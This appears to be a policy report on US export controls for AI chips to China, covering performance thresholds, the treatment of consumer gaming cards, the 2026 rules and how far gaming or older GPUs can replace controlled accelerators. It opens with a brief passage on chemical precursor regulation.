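The European rules most obviously burden private customers. An amateur who used a restricted chemical at full strength has to apply for a licence, switch to a weaker product or give up. Even a professional has to explain his work to a shop assistant, who may refuse the sale because the explanation sounds odd.

Sellers' costs are mostly staff time and lost orders. Staff have to question customers, keep up with the list and decide within a day whether to report a sale. A large distributor can train a specialist, but a small shop may find it easier to stop stocking the product. In its public consultation, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the European Commission asked about these costs and about the effect on fundamental rights. Checks on buyers affect rights because they create files on people who have done nothing wrong. CISA officials raised a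 similar concern about voluntary screening in the United States, which would require them to collect birth dates and Social Security numbers.

American companies paid for fences, plans and background checks under CFATS, yet much of the industry wanted to keep it. The National Association of Chemical Distributors lobbied for renewal. In GAO's interviews, representatives of six companies and three trade associations all named the end of watchlist screening as the biggest security problem since the program lapsed, and private companies cannot consult the list themselves. The sample was small, and GAO chose the companies from those that had been in the program. Those companies had already paid for much of what it required, and any that voluntarily keep up their security now compete with rivals that may not.

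The draft European drug rules include some relief for small users. The two parliamentary committees proposed lower licence fees for smaller businesses, and waivers or large reductions for certain public-interest laboratories. They also want safeguards for companies that make minor paperwork errors.

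## Which graphics chips do export controls cover?

American export controls cover AI chips mainly by speed. A company needs a licence to send China any chip above a set speed. Some gaming cards exceed that limit, though companies can export many of them under a licence exception. Only some older data center chips exceed it.

### Gaming cards and accelerators

A graphics processor (GPU) draws pictures on a screen by working out the colours of many pixels at once, doing the same simple arithmetic on each. Training an AI model also consists mostly of simple arithmetic, multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so a chip that is good at one job tends to be good at the other.

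Chip companies now sell separate products for data centers and consumers. An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Accelerators are usually sold for data centers, where thousands of chips may work on one model. Nvidia, the largest supplier, released the A100 accelerator in 2020 and the faster H100 in 2022. A consumer GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, is sold mainly for gaming and desktop work but can also run AI. Accelerators usually have faster memory and links to neighbouring chips than consumer GPUs do.

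### The first rule

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the A100 or the forthcoming H100, as Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing. That October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, published the first general rule on such chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to BIS, China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, develop autonomous weapons, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and was using AI to track its own citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's access to the computing power for these uses.

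Earlier American controls on help for foreign weapons programs generally applied only when the exporter knew that a transaction would contribute to one. BIS argued, in a passage about chipmaking, that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries had made this harder to know. In the 1980s, licensing officers had tried to find out who would use a drum of thiodiglycol. The end user mattered much less under the 2022 rule, which required a licence for the listed chips for any buyer in China. Most applications faced a "presumption of denial", which the exporter had to overcome to get a licence.

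The rule added two entries to the American control list, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Entry 3A090 covered chips that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions. This first rule didn't cover gaming cards, which lacked such fast links because a gaming computer usually has only one card and doesn't need them.

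BIS put slower chips in another entry, 3A991.p. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), this entry began at 8 trillion operations a second and carried only anti-terrorism controls. Those controls apply to exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an ordinary Chinese company could still buy these chips without a licence.

### How to calculate TPP

The rules now measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

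Nvidia advertises 312 trillion operations a second for the A100 on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, at 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. Without the multiplication, a company could make the same chip look twice or half as fast by choosing a different bit length. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

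Chipmakers also advertise speeds twice as high, which a chip can reach only if it can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. TPP excludes these higher speeds. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800.

| Chip | Main market | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | Data centers | 125 | 2,000 | 58% below |
| A100 (2020) | Data centers | 312 | 4,992 | 4% above |
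| RTX 4090 (2022) | Gaming | 330.3 | 5,285 | 10% above |
| H100 (2022) | Data centers | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 times as high |

Press coverage of the newest rule is roughly consistent with the H100 figure of 15,824 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the rule's limit of 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

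The RTX 4090 has a slightly higher TPP than the A100. But TPP is a theoretical maximum that doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so it doesn't show which of the two would train a large model faster.

### What changed in October 2023

Nvidia had avoided the condition about links between chips by selling Chinese customers versions of its accelerators with slower links. BIS dropped that condition in October 2023. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, a measure called performance density replaced it.

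Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Regulators use it to cover small chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one. Under the 2023 test, a data center chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Exporters have to notify BIS before selling China chips somewhat below these limits, a range lawyers call a "gray zone".

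The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, partly because chips could reach China through them. Licence applications for most of the added countries carried a presumption of approval. The requirement also applied to companies headquartered in China, even if they took delivery elsewhere. BIS gave exporters five new "red flags" to look for in an order.

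Companies had complained that the 2022 rule was too complex and had taken effect too quickly. BIS simplified the chip entry and gave companies about 30 days before most of the new rule took effect on 17 November 2023. But it defended the speed of the first rule, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

After BIS removed the condition about links, a gaming card could need a licence because of its speed alone, and the RTX 4090 did. BIS then had to decide how to treat a product that people bought mainly to play games.

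### Designed or marketed for data centers

BIS distinguishes chips "designed or marketed" for data centers from all others. If a chip is not designed or marketed for data centers and its TPP is below 4,800, the chip entry doesn't cover it, whatever its performance density. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the exporter needs a licence unless they qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without one.

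The exception for shipments to China is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter tells BIS about the sale in advance, and BIS can let it go ahead or require a full application. In April 2024, BIS moved exports that need no notice into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (Publicnow, 2024). An RTX 4090 bound for China therefore gets some official scrutiny, but much less than an H100.

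The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* that BIS keep this arrangement for now, mainly because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not work around. For example, if BIS treated any card with more than a certain amount of memory as a data center product, Nvidia could sell a card just under the limit and the buyer could add memory later. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops already upgrade the memory on gaming cards and rebuild them to fit data center racks.

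Another reason to keep it is that gaming cards reach millions of ordinary buyers through distributors and shops. A licence could cover a bulk shipment to a distributor, but officials would learn little from it about who bought the cards afterwards. BIS is also used to much smaller numbers. It expected its 2026 policy on H200 chips to add about 100 applications a year.

Nvidia has its own reasons to keep consumer and data center GPUs separate. IAPS estimates that a high-end consumer GPU costs less than a tenth as much as a data center GPU, so Nvidia would lose money if data centers bought gaming cards instead. It has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, and its driver licence forbids the use of consumer GPUs in data centers. The performance limits apply whether or not the buyer agrees to them, but the licence is hard to enforce against a Chinese buyer who has already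 paid for the card.

One objection to the line is that it depends on what the maker intended rather than how the buyer uses the cards. A buyer could build a data center by putting a thousand gaming cards in a warehouse, and the cards would still not have been designed or marketed for one. IAPS thought that Chinese organisations were probably already using American consumer GPUs for small and medium-sized AI work, and that the exception gave them partial legal access to the cards. Nvidia would also have reason to make gaming cards better at AI if they became the only product it could sell freely in China.

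The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no longer relies on a chip's description when it doesn't know the designer. Many companies design chips but pay a factory, called a foundry, to make them. A January 2025 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled and meant for data centers, unless the designer has approved status or the foundry can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways a foundry can show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presumption doesn't solve the problem of gaming cards from an established company like Nvidia, whose consumer products really are for consumers.

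The line is probably the best available for now. How well it works depends on how BIS uses the exception, which it can refuse for one card or one buyer without writing a new definition. IAPS recommended refusing it for any future consumer card well suited to large AI jobs and for buyers on BIS's list of restricted organisations. It also recommended that chip companies be required to check their customers more carefully as a condition of using the exception. All of this takes staff, and IAPS described BIS as understaffed and dependent on outdated tools.

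### The H200 and the rules of 2026

| Date of rule | Main change for AI chips |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for China for chips that combine high speed with fast links |
| October 2023 | Test based on TPP and performance density, more countries, exception for consumer GPUs |
| April 2024 | Separate exception for exports that need no advance notice |
| December 2024 | New control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator |
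| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced |
| January 2025 | Presumption that certain chips from unapproved designers are for data centers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries |

The US has also loosened its rules. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.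 The new TPP limit is more than four times the threshold at which a chip needs a licence.

Exporters still have to apply and meet several conditions. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and sales to China must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application's description. The Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

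BIS also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number the company has shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 100,000 units, for example, up to 50,000 could go to China and Macau. A chip made only for the Chinese market has no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in a press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The 2022 rule had treated access to much slower chips as a military danger. The two positions are compatible if only chips near the current frontier are dangerous, or if the customer checks work well. Whether the checks work depends largely on what happens after delivery, when the laboratory's tests no longer help.

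### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, limits this for companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide those companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. About 750 H100s or 2,400 A100s have that much TPP combined. Data centers that operate as one system count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings.

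The total covers only computing power that the data center provides to these companies. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

An exporter also has to ask how the data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A chip seller therefore gains little from the kind of ignorance that helped Alcolac in court.

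The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports them. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

BIS and some exporters' lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licences since November 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported. In November 2026 it argued that the old rule had also always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, and chips in a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user. Morrison Foerster called such claims about past deals "significant but contestable". The dispute matters because BIS has told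 companies to report themselves if they broke the rule as the agency now interprets it.

### Older data center chips

The A100 has needed a licence for China since late August 2022, and the H100 has needed one since before its release. Both are slow enough for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 for the H200 and "less advanced chips", but the A100 would qualify only if BIS accepted that it was still on sale in the United States that month. The policy applies only to direct exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A data center in Singapore that applied to sell its used A100s to a Chinese buyer would therefore probably be refused.

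The V100, the A100's predecessor, is below the limits. Its TPP is about 2,000 and its area is 815 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 2.5. For chips of that speed, the gray zone starts at a density of 3.2. The T4, a smaller data center chip from 2018, has a TPP of about 1,040, which is too low for the rule to cover it at any density.

However, a chip's age does not determine whether it needs a licence. Nvidia's L4, released in 2023, has a TPP of about 1,940, slightly lower than the V100's, but it needs a licence because its much smaller area, around 294 square millimetres, gives it a performance density of about 6.6.

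A chip below the limits, such as the V100, could still need a licence because of who is buying it or what they are building. The 2022 rule tightened licence requirements for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the American list of restricted buyers, and added a control on parts for Chinese supercomputers.

There is no reliable public count of the older data center chips in China or other countries. One reason is that exporters needed no China chip licence for the A100 before late August 2022, so its early sales left no licence records. They still need none for most V100 sales. Where BIS has figures, American law generally requires it to keep companies' licensing information confidential. Smuggled chips also don't appear in honest records.

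Some governments have begun to ask for better information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. This would not cover chips in China. The American licence requirement also applies when one company in China transfers a listed chip to another, but American officials would have little chance of hearing about the transfer, especially if neither company reported it.

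## How much can consumer and older GPUs replace controlled accelerators?

Consumer and older GPUs can do a good deal of ordinary AI work, mainly running trained models. They are much weaker substitutes in the largest training runs. The RTX 4090 has a slightly higher TPP than the A100, but a large run needs more than fast arithmetic.

### What a training run needs besides arithmetic

Chips have to hold a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in memory. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes. Training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, by a common rule of thumb, because the software also stores a correction for each one, a more precise copy and some running averages. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 140 gigabytes to run and 1,120 to train. Training it would take the memory of 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s, not counting intermediate results.

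Nvidia's published figures show how its gaming cards differ from its accelerators. Nvidia made the H20, an accelerator with slow arithmetic, for China. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

| Chip | Main market | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Maximum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Data centers | 32 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
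| A100 | Data centers | 80 | 2,039 | 600 | 400 |
| H20 | Data centers | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | 400 |
| H100 | Data centers | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 700 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | 450 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 32 | 1,792 | 128 | 575 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. If it is too low, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Higher bandwidth lets a company train larger models and use its chips more efficiently, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains. Nvidia's leading accelerators have high-bandwidth memory, while its gaming and workstation cards have a cheaper, slower kind (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). High-bandwidth memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*),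 so gaming cards are cheap partly because they lack it.

Links matter because a large model has to be spread over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, has no dedicated link to other cards, so its data goes through the computer's general-purpose expansion slot, at a fourteenth of the H100's link speed. Even the accelerators that Nvidia slowed down for China have much faster links than the 4090. The A800, a version of the A100, has a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 4090's small memory makes the problem worse, because the same model has to be split among more cards.

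An H100 does three times as much arithmetic as an RTX 4090 for about one and a half times the power, so the 4090 uses nearly twice as much electricity for the same work. A V100 uses more than three times as much electricity as an H100 for the same work. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of mid-2025 drew well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Companies already struggle to get permits and power for a site that size, and doubling the power needed would rule out many places.

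Reliability becomes a problem with this many cards. If each card breaks down once in five years on average, about 13 would fail every day among 23,000 cards, and about 320 among 585,000, or one every four and a half minutes. A failure can halt the run until the software drops the card and returns to the last saved copy of the model. Accelerators fail too, but a company needs fewer of them and can get help from the manufacturer. IAPS says support and warranties are harder to get for gaming cards in data centers, because Nvidia's driver licence forbids that use.

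Older accelerators, unlike consumer GPUs, fall behind newer accelerators mostly in arithmetic speed. A V100 has nearly five times the link speed of an RTX 4090 and almost as much memory bandwidth, but well under half the arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over ten years at those rates, arithmetic would get about 127 times faster and memory about eight times larger and faster. Older accelerators also lack the shorter number formats that let later chips do more operations per second.

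The same team calculated that the fastest controlled data center chips outperformed the fastest uncontrolled ones by a factor of 23.6, and that the looser American policy on H200-class chips could reduce this factor to 3.54. Chips covered by that policy still need a licence, so 23.6 is a better guide for a buyer who can get only uncontrolled data center chips.

### How many gaming cards would a large run take?

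In theory an RTX 4090 can do 330 trillion operations a second. Chips in a long run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that the cards achieve 30 percent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each card then does:

330 × 10¹² × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.55 × 10²⁰ operations

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. At the rate above, that would require about 23,000 cards. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would require about 585,000 cards.

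OpenAI used roughly 25,000 GPUs for GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. If these were A100s, the same calculation gives 24,700, so its assumptions are about right for accelerators, but they probably overstate the performance of gaming cards. Nvidia's specifications list the RTX 4090 at 330 trillion operations per second only when it adds up results in 16-bit numbers. Developers normally use 32-bit totals in training to keep rounding errors from building up, which halves the RTX 4090's speed but doesn't slow the A100 or H100. Gaming cards' slow links and small memories would also make it hard to reach 30 percent of peak speed.

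| Assumptions, for a run of 100 days | Cards for GPT-4 | Cards for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 330 trillion operations a second, 30 percent use | 23,000 | 585,000 |
| 165 trillion operations a second, 30 percent use | 47,000 | 1.2 million |
| 165 trillion operations a second, 15 percent use | 94,000 | 2.3 million |

The calculation also covers only the final training run. A lab does many smaller experiments first and abandons some of them. The cards also need host computers, a network, cooling and a building. At full power, 585,000 RTX 4090s would draw about 263 megawatts before cooling, compared with 137 megawatts for the roughly 195,000 H100s needed for the same run. However, a buyer could use half as many cards by running them for 200 days, and better training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability.

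*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that such methods have eroded the American advantage and turned chip controls into "leaky proxies". Its main example is the Chinese company Tencent, which used H20s for one of its large models when American rules allowed their sale. This is good evidence about cut-down accelerators but weak evidence about gaming cards. The H20 has less than half the arithmetic speed of an RTX 4090, but four times the memory, four times the memory bandwidth and fourteen times the link speed. Tencent's engineers therefore had to work around slow arithmetic, but not around a gaming card's smaller memory and slower connections.

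An estimate by IFP, another Washington think tank, supports this reading. It compared Nvidia's B300 accelerator with the B30A, a weaker version that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. A training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same total arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, a difference a government could easily cover. A government could also buy more gaming cards, but spending more wouldn't give each card better links.

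### Training across slow links

Slow links would matter less if chips had to exchange data less often. In data parallelism, a standard training method, several complete copies of a model train at once on different parts of the data and regularly combine their results. Kryś and colleagues report that new algorithms reduce this exchange, often by as much as a factor of 500.

A simplified example shows why that helps. Suppose each copy has ten billion parameters, which take up 20 gigabytes and take 160 seconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes ten seconds and the copies synchronise after every step, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time. If they synchronise after every 500 steps, the chips train for 5,000 seconds and are then idle for 160, or about 3 percent of the time.

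The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of about this size on GPUs on different continents, connected over the ordinary Internet. The models did worse on tests than others of similar size, though the startups were mainly trying to show that such training was possible. Prime Intellect later used this approach for only the last part of training another model, INTELLECT-2. That model appeared to do worse than the one it started from, but the training method may not have been the cause. OpenAI and Google have also spread single training runs over several data centers, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, but each of those data centers has a large cluster.

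The new algorithms mainly reduce traffic between complete copies of a model, which limits how much they help gaming cards. By the rule of thumb above, training one copy of a ten-billion-parameter model takes about 160 gigabytes of memory, so seven RTX 4090s would have to share it and exchange data constantly. A trillion-parameter copy would need about 670 cards. Kryś and colleagues call it an open question whether similar savings are possible when a single copy is split between chips.

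The algorithms also do not reduce the amount of arithmetic. Volunteers have pooled large numbers of GPUs before. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had about 280,000 at its peak, more than ten times the number in the GPT-4 calculation. But simulating proteins is very different from AI work, and Kryś and colleagues warn against assuming that AI would run at the same total speed. They expect companies with huge data centers to stay ahead because these companies can adopt any useful new method themselves, and they expect export controls on computing power to remain relevant.

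Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, a study of how governments might verify what AI chips are doing, are more definite. They think it unlikely that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will ever be feasible. That is a strong claim after a 500-fold improvement, but they define "very powerful" relative to the best models of the time, so home computers would have to catch up with models that keep improving.

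### Running a finished model

Gaming cards are much better suited to inference, which means running a trained model. Different users' requests are independent, so separate cards can answer them without exchanging data, provided the model fits on one card. An RTX 5090 can hold about 16 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or a few times as many if they are stored less precisely in fewer bits, but the conversation itself also takes up some memory.

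A model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip can process all the words of the user's prompt together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth is the limit. With a 20-gigabyte model and a single user, an RTX 4090 can write at most about 50 tokens a second and an H100 about 167. If many people use the chip at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, which raises the total tokens per second on both chips.

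Gaming cards are therefore more competitive at prefill (processing the prompt) than at generating the answer, while old accelerators are more competitive at generating. A V100 processes a prompt slowly, but it has nearly the same memory bandwidth as an RTX 4090, so it could generate the answer almost as fast.

Large models are harder to run on consumer GPUs because they have to be split across many cards. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could in theory serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. About 270,000 RTX 5090s would have the same total memory bandwidth. But DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, which would fill 21 of these cards even at 8 bits each, and the cards would have to pass data to one another for every token.

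Companies now also use inference to develop models. In the later stages of training, a lab has its model produce many answers, which is inference, and rewards the good ones. Kryś and colleagues consider these stages particularly suitable for chips with slow connections. A company with too few accelerators could therefore also benefit in training if gaming cards did some of this work.

### What the stockpiling study predicted

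IAPS based its advice to keep gaming cards under separate rules on simulations of how many high-end consumer GPUs Chinese organisations could acquire by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible. It also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing. The study dates from about 2024, judging by the budget request it cites.

| Scenario | What the buyers do | How IAPS judged it |
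|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Import cards legally while avoiding purchases that would provoke stricter controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely work and policy on consumer GPUs doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Spend heavily on legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would react, but useful as an upper limit |
| Improved enforcement | Import legally with less access to the market, and smuggle as well | Shows what better policy could achieve |

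IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly two-thirds. A high-end card sold for less than a tenth of the price of a data center GPU and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. However, IAPS estimated that data center GPUs would be about three times as fast at training large models in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. A card with a third of the speed at a tenth of the price still gives a little over three times the performance per dollar.

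IAPS was fairly optimistic about the engineering. It expected driver software, the size of the cards and the lack of support to cause trouble, but thought a determined team could manage these problems and would end up with somewhat slower training. With the stockpile, the team could quickly reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model using as much computing power as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, but it would not keep up with the frontier.

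It would also provide only about a fifth or less of the computing power of the AI chips that IAPS expected Chinese companies to make. IAPS thought those chips would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards, so it expected buyers to have little reason to use gaming cards, except in the short term, if China could make enough of its own chips and they had good software.

### The forecast against 2026

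Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI in 2026, according to an October Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Most were RTX 5090s, which are gaming cards, or RTX Pro 6000Ds and RTX Pro 5000s, which are workstation cards meant for professional desktop computers. The report doesn't count gaming cards separately, but IAPS's forecast of up to millions over a decade no longer looks high. The buyers use the cards for simpler jobs such as prefill, which suit the cards' strengths.

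Whether the purchases stayed below a fifth of China's own output depends on the estimate of that output. UDN's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a fuller account of the same report, puts the expected supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million, about a million of them made abroad. A million Nvidia cards would equal 29 percent of that number. UDN adds that these cards are weaker in most respects than Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the best Chinese chips, so their share of computing power may be near the fifth that IAPS predicted.

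A January estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) implies a much larger share. *New AI Chip Export Policy China Strategically Incoherent and Unenforceable* calculated that a million H200s would add 250 percent to the computing power China would install in 2026 from domestic chips alone, which puts domestic output at about 400,000 H200s. A million cards as fast as the RTX 4090 have the arithmetic speed of about 330,000 H200s, or more than 80 percent of that output. At the card's slower training speed, the share is about 40 percent. Chinese production may have grown faster than CFR expected. In any case, the forecast was about a stockpile built up over years, so one year of purchases can't confirm or refute it.

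*Chip Smuggling*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, totals allegations of diverted or missing chips at the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The gaming and workstation cards bought in 2026 could, on paper, have a similar amount of raw computing power.

The price advantage has shrunk. Nvidia's list price for the RTX 5090 is $1,999, but by October 2026 Tom's Hardware could find it only from three resellers, at $7,199 or more. If data center chip prices had stayed the same, that increase would reduce IAPS's three- to sixfold advantage to between 0.8 and 1.7 times. Chinese companies buying in bulk may pay less than individual American buyers, so the advantage could have shrunk by less than this.

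Price may not matter much. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that his company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, never money. A company in that position will buy an expensive substitute if it can get one.

The speed gap between accelerators and consumer GPUs has widened sooner than IAPS forecast, at least in rated speed. Nvidia's B200 accelerator is rated at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and its consumer RTX 5090 at about 420 trillion, a ratio already above five. IAPS estimated actual training speed, which also depends on memory and software, so the ratio in training could be different.

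IAPS also expected demand for gaming cards to fall if China produced enough AI chips and had good software for them. Chinese output more than doubled in 2026, but demand grew faster and far exceeded five million chips. Software also contributed to the purchases, because most Chinese engineers learned to program AI chips with Nvidia's CUDA and many find Huawei's alternative harder to use. Since the prediction depended on both production and software, the million cards are weaker evidence against IAPS's argument than they may seem.

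### Orders that Nvidia may not fill

Demand is even larger for the next workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders exceed six million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies want the cards mainly for inference. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia* adds that they had shown little interest in such cards earlier because they hoped for looser American rules.

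Most of these orders will probably go unfilled for some time. Nvidia told partners they might receive 5 to 10 percent of what they requested, and one source said Nvidia could make no more than three million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that Chinese companies expect only tens of thousands by early 2027, about 1 percent of the orders. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so six million is a poor measure of real demand.

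The bottleneck is manufacturing capacity at TSMC, Nvidia's main chipmaker. People in the industry expect Nvidia to give much of that capacity to Rubin, its next data center platform, from 2027. Aarne and Petrie predicted a limit of this kind, arguing that there were probably too few consumer GPUs for anyone to build a large stockpile. They also wrote in 2025 that major companies did not take advantage of these cards' low cost, for legal and practical reasons, but by late 2026 large Chinese companies were doing so.

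### Refitted cards and old accelerators

Chinese workshops make gaming cards fit into servers by moving the processor and memory chips to a new, slimmer board with a different cooler. Tom's Hardware described this for the RTX 4090 after the October 2023 rule (*Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*) and for the RTX 5090 in 2025 (*RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China*). Chinese cloud servers have also contained cards with twice the original memory, according to OC3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D*.

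Adding memory lets a card run a larger model, but its links to other cards stay slow. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc tìm cách qua mặt Mỹ để sở hữu chip* notes that a refitted RTX 5090 adds computing power, but a group of them still doesn't equal a professional AI cluster, and that refitting can damage the processor, memory or solder joints.

The scale of this trade is uncertain. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware guessed in *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* that workshops were converting thousands of cards a day, and partly blamed them for the shortage in American shops. Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* cautions that nobody has independently verified the footage in full, and that the number of cards and their destination are unknown. Tom's Hardware also mentioned reports that Nvidia had stopped making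 the RTX 5090, which Nvidia denies. Nvidia does admit to supply problems, and these would explain much of the shortage even if the workshops played no part.

Demand for refitted cards has sometimes been weak. In April 2025, Tech Critter's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB Dumped by Chinese Data Centers* relayed a report that some Chinese companies were removing such cards from their servers and reselling them. The data centers were using less than 20 percent of their capacity and needed more than 70 percent to make a profit. The account is third-hand, but it fits the weak interest in lesser Nvidia cards at the time, since a company with idle servers has no reason to put up with a substitute's faults.

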